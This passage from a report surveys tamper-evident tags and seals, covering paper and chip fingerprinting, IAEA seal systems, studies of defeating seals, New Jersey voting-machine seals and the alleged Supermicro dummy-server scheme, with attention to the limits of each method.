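3. Inspectors arrive, perhaps a day or two later, and check that each tag is authentic, unopened and unmoved.
4. They count the tags and the warheads, which they may only look at. The numbers must agree.

A country with six warheads at each of two sites but only ten tags can tag every warhead at one site but not at both, and it cannot bring in more tags once the verifier has named a site. A verifier who chooses between the sites at random therefore has at least an even chance of exposing the shortage. The countries would not have to declare how many warheads they kept at each site.

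The prototype uses accelerometers and gyroscopes to detect movement. It was meant to signal any shift of more than a metre and ignore anything under 0.75 metres, figures that DeLand and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. Distinguishing slow, deliberate movement from ordinary vibration remains difficult. The designers also intended to fix a reflective particle tag to the case to identify it, so the buddy tag would depend on the older tag's resistance to copying as well as on a tamper-evident enclosure.

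The buddy tag's main drawback is that it is not tied to a particular weapon. DeLand and colleagues let any buddy tag stand for any warhead, deliberately relaxing Fetter and Garwin's requirement that nobody can move a tag from one weapon to another. Critics have repeatedly objected that the holder could display a dummy beside each tag and hide the real warhead elsewhere. Sealing the containers or taking radiation measurements on a random sample would make this harder, but would bring back some of the intrusion that the buddy tag was meant to avoid.

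The verifier must also be able to tell whether anything leaves the site between the announcement and the inspection. A warhead is much easier to smuggle out than a missile, but the project did not study how to monitor the perimeter. The project had also not yet done a vulnerability analysis, which DeLand and colleagues put last on their list of further work.

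## Random marks against counterfeit goods and chips

Random marks also have commercial uses, such as letting a buyer or customs officer check whether a box of medicine, a banknote or a chip is one that the genuine maker recorded. The marks may be intrinsic to the object, like the tangle of fibres in a sheet of paper, or added to it, like the flakes in a reflective particle tag.

An intrinsic mark is harder to transfer to another object than an added mark, because there is no joint between the mark and the object. But it identifies only the part that carries it. The fibres of a cardboard box still match after somebody refills the box with fake pills. An added mark is only as secure as its bond to the object. The fibres of a paper label identify the label and not the bottle, so they still match if somebody moves the label to another bottle.

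### The texture of paper

*Forgery* (Buchanan et al., 2005) reported that almost all paper documents, plastic cards and product packaging have a unique code in their microscopic surface imperfections. The team's reader sweeps a focused laser across the surface while detectors record the reflected light at four angles. Surface roughness makes the brightness fluctuate, and software converts the fluctuations into 1s and 0s. Each code is only 200 to 500 bytes, according to *Surfaces have built-in "fingerprints"* (Dumé, 2005). Buchanan's team could still identify a sheet of paper after crumpling it into a ball, soaking it, baking it at 180 °C and scrubbing it with abrasives.

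Reports of the error rate conflict. Scientific American's *Paper's Natural 'Fingerprint' Could Be Built-In Passport Protection* puts the chance that two sheets have indistinguishable codes at less than 1 in 10⁷², while Dumé gives 1 in 10²⁷. Both give about 1 in 10²⁰ for smooth plastic cards. All these figures extend a statistical model far beyond the measurements, since nobody could compare that many objects. Peter Weiss of *Science News* noted that some of the researchers had financial ties to a company already making the readers.

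An ordinary flatbed scanner can also read the texture, as Clarkson, Weyrich and colleagues (2009) showed in *Fingerprinting Blank Paper Using Commodity Scanners*. A scanner's lamp lights the page from one side, so a fibre that slopes towards the lamp looks brighter than one that slopes away. Turning the page by 180° reverses the effect. For each point on the page,

I₀ − I₁₈₀ = s × ρ × n,

where I₀ and I₁₈₀ are the brightness in the two scans, s is a constant for the scanner, ρ is how much light the paper reflects at that point, and n is the slope along the direction of the scan. Two more scans, at 90° and 270°, give the slope in the other direction.

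The software picks 100 small patches and compares each with 32 random patterns of slopes. Each comparison gives one bit, which records whether the patch resembles the pattern or its opposite. The resulting 3,200 bits go through the same kind of error correction and hashing as a PUF key. The maker can print the protected fingerprint on the sheet as a signed barcode, so a reader can check it without a network connection.

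Toreini, Shahandashti and Hao (2017), in *Texture to the Rescue*, shone light through the paper instead and photographed the other side, which captures the fibres inside the sheet as well as on its surface. They rejected a sheet if more than 40% of its 2,048 bits had changed. The table compares the two methods after rough treatment.

| Condition of the sheet | Bits changed on average (Clarkson and colleagues) | Genuine sheets rejected (Toreini and colleagues) |
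|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 3.1% | 0% |
| Scribbled on | 8.9% | 0% |
| Printed on | 17.6% | No test |
| Soaked and dried | 17.8% | 0% |
| Crumpled | No test | 3.2% |

Readings of different sheets differed in about half their bits with both methods, and neither method confused two sheets. Clarkson and colleagues calculated an error probability of 1 in 10¹⁴⁸ for undamaged paper, but they based it on a fit to readings of only five sheets. Their 12,000 comparisons reused 25 readings with different choices of patches. Toreini and colleagues used 100 sheets for their main test and ten for each kind of damage.

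### Gold particles on chips

In *Authentication through residual attention-based processing of tampered optical responses*, Wilson, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose marking chips with gold particles 75 nanometres across. A drop of water containing the particles dries on the surface and leaves them in random positions. A dark-field microscope shows them as bright spots on a dark background. Software measures the position and size of each spot and calculates the distance between every pair. These distances stay the same whatever the chip's angle under the microscope. In *AI-assisted photonic detector identifies fake semiconductor chips* (Dumé, 2024), the project's leader, Alexander Kildishev, explains that anyone who swaps the chip would have to put all the particles back in their original places.

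Heat and abrasion can also disturb the particles, so a strict comparison would reject genuine chips that had aged. The team at Purdue University therefore trained a neural network, RAPTOR, to distinguish ageing from tampering. It takes the 56 largest spots from each of the enrolled and new patterns, matches them by size, and classifies the change. RAPTOR was right 97.6% of the time, compared with 91.2% for a much simpler method that averages the distance from each spot to the nearest spot in the other pattern.

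All of the ageing and tampering in this test was simulated. The team photographed about 2,400 real particles in 40 images, but these were on bare silicon rather than embedded in chip packaging, as Dumé's article describes. The team used the images to train the software that finds the spots and to check that the particles spread evenly. For the tampering test, a computer generated new patterns. It simulated ageing with random shifts of around 5% of the image's width, and tampering with shifts of around 3.5% to 10% and tears that the simulated attacker filled with new particles.

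Wilson and colleagues consider 5% to be worse than normal wear, but they did not measure how real packages age. The result therefore shows how well RAPTOR separates two mathematical models of damage. Kildishev calls it "a proof of concept" in Purdue University's *Purdue deep-learning innovation secures semiconductors against counterfeit chips* (2024).

Even at face value, an accuracy of 97.6% means 24,000 wrong answers in a million chips. The published figure does not separate false alarms from missed tampering. If both error rates are 2.4% and 1,000 of the million chips have been tampered with, the verifier would catch 976 of them and miss 24. It would also get 23,976 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 26 would be real. RAPTOR could still be useful for screening if the verifier had a more accurate way to examine the chips it flagged.

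### Reading the glue

A tag developed at MIT has its random pattern in the joint between the tag and the object. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A Packageless Anti-Tampering Tag Utilizing Unclonable Sub-THz Wave Scattering*. It is meant to stop people from moving genuine radio tags to fake goods. Existing tags often use fragile materials that tear when peeled off, but Lee and colleagues note that gentle or solvent-assisted removal can leave such a tag usable.

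Their tag is a chip about two millimetres square. The glue beneath it contains metal particles about 0.3 millimetres across. A reading has four steps:

1. A reader about four centimetres away sends the chip a signal at around 263 gigahertz, which has a wavelength of about a millimetre.
2. The chip directs part of the signal down through its own silicon into the glue.
3. The metal particles and the surface of the object scatter the waves.
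4. The chip collects some of the scattered waves and returns them to the reader.

The chip repeats this for 16 combinations of outgoing and receiving slots, and the verifier compares the results with those from enrolment.

A fragile tag protects against transfer only if the transfer breaks it. The MIT tag's fingerprint depends on how the chip, the glue and the object's surface fit together. Removing the chip disturbs that fit, even if the chip and the object are undamaged, and fresh glue has a different pattern. In MIT News' *This tiny, tamper-proof ID tag can authenticate almost anything*, Ruonan Han, one of the developers, says that the responses are impossible to duplicate as long as the counterfeiter destroys the glue interface. But the glue stays intact if someone removes the part of the object under the tag, as with the tank's mudguard.

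To test the tag, the researchers pressed the chip against interchangeable samples of silicone glue mixed with iron powder. Readings of different samples differed 3.6 times as much, on average, as repeated readings of the same sample. A neural network trained on 820 pairs of readings then judged 153 other pairs with 99.34% accuracy, or one mistake. The experiment shows that the chip can distinguish glue patterns, but not how reliably a careful transfer would change the pattern, because the researchers did not peel tags off objects and stick them back on.

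### Printed patterns and their copies

A copy-detection pattern is cheaper because the maker only has to print it. It is a dense grid of random black and white cells, printed as finely as the press allows, sometimes inside a QR code. Ink spreads on the paper, so the print never exactly matches its digital template. Scanning and reprinting the pattern loses more detail, and the verifier looks for that loss by comparing the print with the template. But because the pattern comes from a design, a counterfeiter who recovers the template and has a similar press can print it about as well as the maker can.

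In *Machine learning attack on copy detection patterns*, Chaban, Taran and colleagues (2021) used 720 patterns from two industrial presses to test whether a neural network could recover the templates from scans. In patterns with equal numbers of black and white cells, the network got about 6% to 8% of the cells wrong, compared with 18% to 20% for a simple brightness threshold. The researchers then printed copies from the recovered templates and tried to detect them.

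A detector trained only on genuine prints from one press accepted 26% of the copies and rejected 11% of the genuine prints. For the other press, it accepted no copies but rejected 10% of the genuine prints. When copies were added to the training data, both error rates were 2–3% for the first press and about 0.2% for the second. However, a real verifier will not have examples of every counterfeiter's work.

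Detection has since improved. In *Diffusion-Based Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns*, Atoki, Tkachenko and colleagues (2026) tested a new detector on the same collection of prints and copies. The detector adapts an image-generating model to recognise the characteristic flaws of each press. Its average error rate was 2.3%, compared with about 28% when each print was compared directly with its template. It accepted 0.5% of copies and rejected 4.2% of genuine prints, which would mean 42,000 false alarms per million genuine packages. In a separate test, it rejected every copy of two types left out of its training. These tests used one scanner and two presses.

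Checking a pattern with a phone is harder. *Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns via Cross-Camera Dual-Synthetic Referencing* (Oleksiyuk, Chaban and Voloshynovskiy, 2026) measured the chance that a genuine print would score better than a copy, using small blocks of about 21 by 21 cells. When photographs from two iPhone models were compared with the template, that chance ranged from 0.50, no better than a coin toss, to 0.69, depending on the phone and the measure of similarity.

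The researchers then enrolled each print by photographing it with a different phone. A neural network used this photograph and the template to predict how the print should look to the verifier's phone, which raised the score to about 0.99. The enrolment photograph records how the ink happened to spread on that print, which a counterfeiter cannot reproduce from the template alone. The pattern becomes an individual random mark, like the fibres in paper, but loses some of its cost advantage because the maker must photograph every print and keep the records. The copies in the experiment came from recovered templates, so the result does not cover a counterfeiter who also tries to imitate the ink spread.

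### Counterfeiters and deceiving holders

A counterfeiter usually sells to someone who wants the genuine product, so the buyer has good reason to check the item with their own phone, report a failed check and hand the item over for closer examination. The counterfeiter has to deceive many such buyers, and each copy must cost less than the profit on the item. The genuine manufacturer can also notice when thousands of boxes carry the same mark.

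The holder of an inspected object may be the one trying to deceive the inspector. The holder can study the genuine object for months, may need only a few copies, and can spend far more on each than a seller of fake handbags could. The holder may also choose which objects the inspector sees, or move genuine marks to dummies, as prosecutors allege happened with the serial stickers on servers. Ordinary customers sometimes want to move marks too. According to MIT News, the idea for the terahertz tag came partly from a car wash that used fragile tags to stop customers from moving their membership to another car.

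Russell Cowburn, who worked with Buchanan on the laser method, later promoted it for objects ranging from commercial products to nuclear devices (Cowburn, 2008, in *Laser Surface Authentication*). The commercial tests do not show that it would work against a holder who is trying to deceive the verifier. Toreini and colleagues assume that the verifier can trust the measuring process and gets a fresh measurement of real paper. As with the treaty tags, whether that assumption holds depends on who controls the reading device.

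Clarkson and colleagues also considered a forger who has the original document and knows everything stored in the reader, including which patches it will measure. This forger needs to imitate only those patches. The office printer they tested could not make dots small enough to control the surface precisely, but they left open whether such a forger could succeed. A dishonest holder also has the original. To keep the holder from knowing which patches will be measured, the verifier has to keep control of the reader and choose new patches at each inspection, so that the holder would have to imitate the whole surface.

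## How metal, fibre-optic and adhesive seals record an opening

A random pattern can identify an object, but it does not show whether somebody has opened it. Unlike a lock or an alarm, a seal only keeps evidence of an opening for a later inspection. Many seals are easy to break, but they should be hard to repair. Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, points out that a seal nobody could damage would be useless, because it could not record anything. Cargo companies often use "barrier seals", which combine a lock and a seal.

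Unlike a tag, which should stay the same for as long as the object lasts, a seal has to change permanently when somebody opens it. It also needs a unique identity, because otherwise the holder could cut it off and fit another. A printed number is not enough if the holder can put the same number on a blank seal. In *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, White, Parada and colleagues (2024) therefore require both an identity that nobody can reproduce and features that show if somebody has removed and replaced the seal's wire.

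The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, relies heavily on seals. Inspectors have to examine the whole sealing system, which the agency's 2011 handbook, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, describes as a container, a seal and a means of attaching the seal, such as a wire.

### Metal cap seals

The IAEA has used a copper and brass seal about the size of a coin since the 1960s. It works as follows:

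1. Before issuing the seal, staff mark it with a number and a random pattern of scratches and solder smears on the inside of the cap. They keep an image of the pattern.
2. The inspector threads a wire through the container's fittings, puts the ends into the seal and snaps the cap onto its base.
3. At a later visit, the inspector examines the container and the wire, cuts the wire and takes the seal away, usually leaving a new one in its place.
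4. Staff at the agency's headquarters in Vienna compare the inside of the cap with the stored image.

To open the container, someone has to break the wire, pull it out or open the cap. This damages the metal, or leaves scratches that do not match the original cap's if someone has fitted a different one. The seal needs no power and can be checked years later, but it does not show when the container was opened.

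The main drawback is that the inspector cannot finish the check on the spot. By the time IAEA staff in Vienna find a problem, the inspector has left the site and the container may be under a new seal. Comparing scratches by eye also takes a lot of work. In 2011 the IAEA planned to automate the comparison with laser surface authentication, the technique Cowburn promoted for commercial goods, and to check the wire for breaks with an electrical probe.

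### Passive fibre-optic seals

The Cobra seal replaces the wire with a loop of many thin plastic fibres. The inspector threads the loop through the container's fittings and encloses both ends in the seal's body. Closing the body cuts some of the fibres at random. When the inspector shines a light into the ends of the loop, the fibres produce a pattern of bright and dark points, which a camera magnifies and records.

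The inspector takes the first picture immediately after closing the seal and compares it with a new one at each later visit. If somebody has cut the loop or replaced the seal, the pictures will differ. Nobody can prepare a copy in advance because the Cobra's pattern does not exist until the seal closes, whereas the metal cap gets its identity before it leaves Vienna. A newer version, the Cobra V, also has reflective particles moulded into its plastic body, much like the tags Sandia developed for missiles.

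The evidence stays in the arrangement of the fibres, and the inspector can read it without removing the seal. Like the metal cap, the Cobra does not record when it was opened. The check also depends on the stored picture and the inspector's visual judgement. Tolk warns that experienced operators may miss a small shift in a particle tag's pattern, and the same could be true here.

Some containers of spent nuclear fuel are under water, where inspectors cannot easily take photographs. For these the IAEA uses a sealing bolt that replaces one of the ordinary bolts in the lid. The bolt contains randomly arranged metal discs, which a reader identifies by their ultrasonic echoes, and a separate part that breaks if somebody tries to remove the bolt. Because the two features are separate, the reader can still identify a broken bolt, so the inspector can tell whether the original seal was opened or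 replaced with a different one.

### Active fibre-optic seals

An active seal monitors its own loop. The IAEA's Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) sends a pulse of light through a glass fibre about every 125 milliseconds. If a pulse fails to return, the seal records the date, time and duration of the interruption. To avoid detection, someone who cut the fibre would have to rejoin it before the next pulse, and in 2011 the agency knew of no way to splice it that quickly.

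A log is useful on a door that staff have to open regularly. The inspector can compare the recorded openings with the ones the operator has declared, and the same seal can remain in use. The IAEA can also read the seal remotely or connect it to a surveillance camera. The fibre can be more than a kilometre long, and up to 32 seals can share one connection.

The seal authenticates its log with secret keys, so anyone who extracts the keys can forge the records, as with a processor that signs attestations. To prevent this, the seal erases its keys if switches detect that the housing has been opened or if a foil of fine wires covering the inside detects drilling. An emergency battery, which lasts about ten years, powers the erasure even if the main batteries are dead.

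Those main batteries last only two years. *Choosing Seals* (2020) advises buyers of reusable electronic seals to consider failure rates, battery replacement, the environment and the risk of theft. A verifier who finds a dead seal does not know whether anyone opened the container after the seal stopped working.

### Adhesive seals

An adhesive seal is a strip or label stuck across a joint. Some seals use a brittle film that tears when lifted. Others have a patterned layer between the film and the glue, so lifting the film leaves part of the layer behind and reveals a word such as "VOID". The *TAG4TRUST Seal System*, from the French nuclear company Framatome, includes a sticker of this second type and an application for tracking the seals and reporting incidents.

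Lifting an adhesive seal leaves evidence in the film and on the surface beneath it that an inspector can see without special equipment. This works only if the glue holds better than the layer that is supposed to fail, and dirt, weak paint, heat, cold or solvents can prevent that. The IAEA uses its adhesive seal only for temporary jobs of 24 hours or less, so a verifier who wants to leave a label on a server for a year would need separate evidence that it works for that long.

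Johnston notes that on consumer packaging, the only sign that there should be a seal is often on the seal itself. If the label comes away cleanly, the customer has no reason to suspect that one is missing. A verifier therefore needs a separate record of where every seal should be.

### What the IAEA uses now

The IAEA reports that it verified 27,900 seals in 2021, and Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at more than 24,000. The agency is replacing both the metal cap seal and the EOSS.

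The metal cap's successor is the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate. It has no battery or electronics, and an inspector can fit it without tools. Unique patterns are etched into its parts. The inspector photographs the seal when fitting it, then checks it at the next visit with a handheld reader, which gives the result immediately. The reader also records who fitted and checked the seal, where and when. The IAEA planned to expand the seal's use from 2023, and *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025) reports that the seal is still gradually replacing the metal cap.

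IAEA experts say that nobody can replicate or replace the etched parts without being detected. The agency has an independent body assess all its sealing systems for vulnerabilities, which is better than relying on the designer's word. In *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021) describe having to balance security against cost and ease of use.

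The Active Universal Asymmetric Seal is replacing the EOSS, and by mid-2025 it was in use at eight facilities in four countries. The IAEA finished designing a wireless version in 2024. It also reports that its cameras, measuring systems and electronic seals together achieved more than 99.9% availability over the year to June 2025, though this figure doesn't measure how reliably the equipment would detect tampering.

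A passive seal has to react to an opening but otherwise stay unchanged for years, which is hard to achieve. White and colleagues at Sandia built a plastic seal filled with coloured beads that turn black when air gets in. The beads also form a random pattern that identifies the seal. Of 83 seals assembled for testing, one darkened by mistake at the start and four more darkened when the researchers inserted the wire. When the researchers later drilled into some of the seals they had exposed to heat, these turned black as intended. But after three or four months at room temperature, some untouched seals had darkened enough to look tampered with. The researchers traced the fault to the rubbery plugs around the wire, which are essential to the design. The IAEA requires a seal that can survive up to three years at temperatures between −50 and 150 °C.

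### Walls, hinges and earlier openings

All of these seals monitor a loop or a joint, so a holder may be able to open a container without disturbing the seal by removing the hinges, or by cutting through a wall and welding it shut again. The IAEA therefore also examines the containers themselves. One system uses a laser to map the dents, pits and cracks on part of the surface in three dimensions, then compares the map with an earlier one to find where someone has cut and rewelded the metal. Inspectors used it on spent-fuel casks in Canada in 2024.

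Another system uses a laser curtain to monitor the space around the containers, and can replace individual seals on casks in storage. The IAEA had installed it at five facilities in four countries by the end of 2024. Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the agency often uses two devices that work differently, such as a seal and a camera, so that one trick or fault is unlikely to disable both.

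A seal cannot show what happened before someone applied it. If the container was already empty, or the server already had a probe inside, an intact seal shows only that nobody has opened it since. The verifier therefore has to examine the contents, then seal the container before losing sight of it.

A seal's evidence is also useless until somebody can inspect it. In June 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the first aim of any visit to Iran would be to check whether the seals on previously inspected nuclear material were intact and whether any of the material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). Two days earlier, an Iranian minister had said there were no plans to let inspectors in. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran, so a broken seal might not show who or what had broken it.

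### Inspection as part of the seal

Johnston argues that a modest seal, used with great care, can detect tampering better than a sophisticated one used badly. Inspectors need to know the weaknesses of the particular seal they are checking and look for signs of the most likely attacks. This takes training and practice, and manufacturers are reluctant to help because publicising a seal's weaknesses could hurt sales. New IAEA inspectors take a six-month introductory course, which covers their whole job and not only seals.

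Electronic readers can make inspectors less careful. According to Johnston, inspectors often accept a reader's result even when the seal shows obvious marks of tampering. With a field-verifiable seal, somebody still has to examine the wire and the container, which the reader does not check.

Most inspectors also have no genuine seal to compare with the one they are checking. Johnston's team copied the kind of clay impressions used as seals in ancient times. The copies shrank as they dried, ending up 7.5% to 9.5% smaller than the originals on average. An inspector could easily miss this difference without an original alongside.

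Time is another constraint. The IAEA made nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, which works out at about eight verified seals per visit. Near radioactive material, every extra minute adds to the inspector's radiation dose. Under this pressure, an inspector may be tempted to report a check without doing it, which Johnston calls a real problem in many programmes. The IAEA's new reader keeps an automatic record, which should make this harder. Johnston's solution is an "anti-evidence" seal, which reveals a secret code that the inspector has to report.

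Under a treaty, the inspector may only be allowed to watch while the facility's staff fit or remove a seal (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005, *Nuclear safeguards and security*). A dishonest employee could leave it partly open or swap it for another. According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, the IAEA lets operators apply seals or remove them, but not both. That rule will be demanding at Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel, where staff will seal and unseal transport casks almost daily for decades.

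The verifier has to control seals before and after use. Somebody with access to unused seals could build in a defect, and carelessly discarded seals can supply parts for counterfeits. *Choosing Seals* recommends putting the same serial number on every separate part of a seal, which makes it harder to assemble a convincing seal from the remains of several. Johnston and colleagues suggest a "keep the used parts" rule for cases where the holder's staff remove the seal. White and colleagues recommend replacing installed seals periodically, because leaving a seal in place longer gives the holder more time to plan an attack on it.

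## What tests and real cases show about defeating seals

By 2006 the Vulnerability Assessment Team had studied 244 kinds of seal in detail and defeated all of them. The team, which Roger Johnston led at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne National Laboratory, also found that planning an attack on a seal often takes only minutes.

### 244 kinds of seal

By early 1997 the team had tested 94 seal designs. Of these, 28 were adhesive tapes, three were electronic, and most of the rest were plastic or metal closures such as cables and bolts. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, count a seal as defeated only if the usual inspection for that seal would miss the entry.

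Four researchers carried out 132 successful attacks on these seals. They used tools and supplies anyone can buy, and information that manufacturers or users would give to anyone who asked. They sometimes also used an ordinary machine shop. Some attacks needed practice and the manual skill of an average artist, but many did not. One person could carry everything needed, in some cases in a trouser pocket.

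Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, raised the count to 289 attacks on 198 designs. The abstract calls the 198 seals "additional" to the earlier ones, but the later total of 244 is too small for that, so 198 is evidently a running total. Johnston, Warner and colleagues, in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, then gave results for 393 attacks on 244 designs. This table covers only the fastest attack on each design:

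| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The means are higher because a few seals were much harder than the rest. All the attack times are for one practised person, and becoming proficient often took much longer than devising the attack. In the 1997 results, the mean was 4.3 minutes and the maximum just over two hours, but those figures covered all 132 attacks, including slower alternatives. The drop to 1.4 minutes therefore does not show that seals had become easier to defeat.

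According to Johnston and Warner, more than half of the 244 designs were in use for critical applications, and about 46 (19%) played a role in nuclear safeguards. The team had not found any seal that took a high-tech attack to defeat, even among those for nuclear use. The study is older than the IAEA's Field Verifiable Passive Seal, so its results do not apply directly to the seals inspectors are now fitting.

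### Price and technology

The most expensive seal cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but price was almost unrelated to how long a seal took to defeat. The correlation was 0.10, so price accounted for about 1% of the variation in attack times. On average, a seal took 0.3 seconds longer to defeat for each extra dollar it cost. The correlation between attack time and level of technology was 0.19, so technology accounted for less than 4% of the variation.

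These correlations are across many kinds of seals, so a manufacturer may still be able to improve a particular seal by spending more on it. Johnston and colleagues limit their conclusion about electronic seals to "the way the seals are currently designed and used". But a verifier cannot take a high price or a microprocessor as evidence of security.

### How inspectors would have done

It is less certain how often real inspectors would have missed these attacks. Johnston and Garcia explain in their paper on analysing such tests that sponsors rarely pay for blind trials, in which inspectors don't know which seals the team has attacked. Most sponsors are satisfied with a description or demonstration. When managers send inspectors, they often choose their best ones. These inspectors know they are taking part in a test, so they may also suspect untouched seals, which in most applications is about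 as harmful as missing an attack.

The team graded each attack by the most careful inspection it would survive:

1. the normal inspection for that seal;
2. an unusually careful look at the outside;
3. a careful look at the inside and outside after opening the seal;
4. examination with the best forensic techniques available.

About 15% of the 289 attacks received the fourth grade because the team could not think of any way to detect them. It knew of some way to detect the other 85%. The attack times do not show whether an inspector who had trained on a particular attack, and had time to look for it, would detect it.

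In other respects the tests may have made the seals look more secure than they are. The team had limited time and money and could never be sure it had found the best attack, while a determined holder might keep trying for years.

The closest thing to a test of inspectors used consumer packaging instead of seals. At a symposium in 2006, 71 experts in tamper detection tried to identify packages that a student on Johnston's team had opened and reclosed using low-tech methods. Johnston and Warner report that the experts did no better than random guessing. Their general expertise evidently did not help them much, but the test did not measure how well they would have done after practising on samples of the same attacks.

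### Voting machines in New Jersey

Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton University, studied how officials used seals outside the laboratory. He published a case study of New Jersey's voting machines in 2011 and described it in a series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), beginning with Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*. The machines kept no paper record of each vote, so someone who replaced the software could switch votes from one candidate to another. Appel examined the machines in 2008 as an expert witness for campaigners who were suing the state. He told the court that the seals could protect the software only if all of these conditions held:

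- seals are in place whenever an attacker might want to reach the chip that holds the software;
- nobody can remove the vote cartridge without leaving evidence on its seal;
- nobody can remove the circuit-board cover without disturbing a seal;
- written records reliably reveal a seal with the wrong number;
- no duplicate seals with the same number exist.

None of these conditions held. The circuit-board cover had a place for a seal but no seal, probably because a technician had removed it to change the batteries. The cover also came off without disturbing the seal on the cartridge, and an attacker could quickly defeat that seal. Poll workers forgot to write down the serial numbers about half the time, and counties tended to reuse them. Only the condition about the cartridge depends on how well the seal resists attack, so a much better seal would have made little difference while the cover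 had no seal and poll workers did not reliably record the numbers.

The state responded with new seals, and the campaigners called Johnston as a witness. He testified that the seals were badly chosen and that the state had no protocol for using them. The state proposed four kinds of seal for 10,000 machines, and each kind needed its own training. According to Princeton CITP's *What an expert on seals has to say*, the inspections alone would have cost more than $100,000 per election, or about $10 per machine.

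In February 2010 Judge Linda Feinberg ordered New Jersey to write a protocol for using seals on its voting machines, including training and proper records of serial numbers. The state missed its July deadline. The court then rejected two drafts and in October gave the state another 12 months. Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, as of 2011* (2011) counts four sets of seals and three protocol documents between 2008 and 2010. Appel could not tell whether the officials were stalling or did not care.

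The courts were less worried than Appel about an actual attack. He had shown that he could install vote-stealing software, but only after a team of experts had spent a month with a machine. Feinberg thought an attacker was unlikely to succeed under real conditions, and the appeal judges accepted this in *Assemblyman Reed Gusciora v. Christopher J. Christie* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2013). By then the state had told the court that it had trained 143 county staff and was tracking every machine and seal by computer. The judges still sent the case back for further hearings on testing and training. Their reasoning about the month of work applies to the whole attack on the machine, so it doesn't show that getting past a seal would take long.

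Appel also argues that the public and the losing candidates need the assurance a seal provides, as well as the election officials. But the officials who have custody of the machines also choose the seals, train the inspectors and keep the records, so they are checking their own seals. Princeton CITP's *Why seals can't secure elections* (2011) contrasts this with elections in the 1890s, when witnesses from every party saw the empty ballot box and stayed beside it all day. To get similar assurance from seals, the parties' witnesses would need training on the specific seals used, which Appel doubts is practical.

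### Serial numbers on dummy servers

New Jersey's seals failed mostly through neglect. In the case of Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, a Californian company that makes AI servers, US prosecutors allege deliberate deception. In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom they describe as a broker and "fixer". The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the alleged scheme:

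1. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, using false documents to show that it would keep them.
2. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.
3. The group filled rented warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas, to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. Some were on show during an audit in August 2025.
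4. Before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the same dummies. They used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, then put the dummies back in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them.

The indictment also describes interference with the rest of the audit. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, prosecutors accuse Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space for all the servers.

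On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that he will be sentenced in September 2027. Sun has therefore admitted helping to divert servers, but both articles still attribute the account of the dummy servers to the indictment, so the detail about the hair dryer remains an allegation.

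Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

None of this required defeating a seal. If the stickers came from real servers, as officials reportedly allege, whoever moved them was transferring identity labels. A serial-number sticker is only an inventory tag, but even adhesive labels sold as security seals are often easy to lift in one piece. *Choosing Seals and Using PSA Seals* (2006) says this is usually the most likely attack on such seals, and that manufacturers, vendors and users almost always overestimate how hard it is.

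The dummy servers could not run, so the alleged plan could work only if inspectors checked labels and outward appearance instead of testing the machines. According to prosecutors, the manufacturer's compliance team did this when it recorded 2,107 servers. It is less clear whether the Commerce Department's inspectors made the same mistake. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, writes that the dummies were used to fool them, but the Department of Justice alleges only an attempt to pass the inspection.

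### What a single defeat proves

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* (1997) stresses that a seal is only one part of a security programme, so defeating one does not mean the whole programme has failed. A sealed container may be inside a guarded building with fences and alarms, which an intruder also has to get past. Johnston's team never argued that its results made seals useless.

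This argument is strongest when the attacker is an outsider. A holder who wants to deceive the verifier already has the keys to the building and may also control the guards and the paperwork. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the group falsified several kinds of evidence at once. The surveillance recording was useful because the group had not managed to falsify it.

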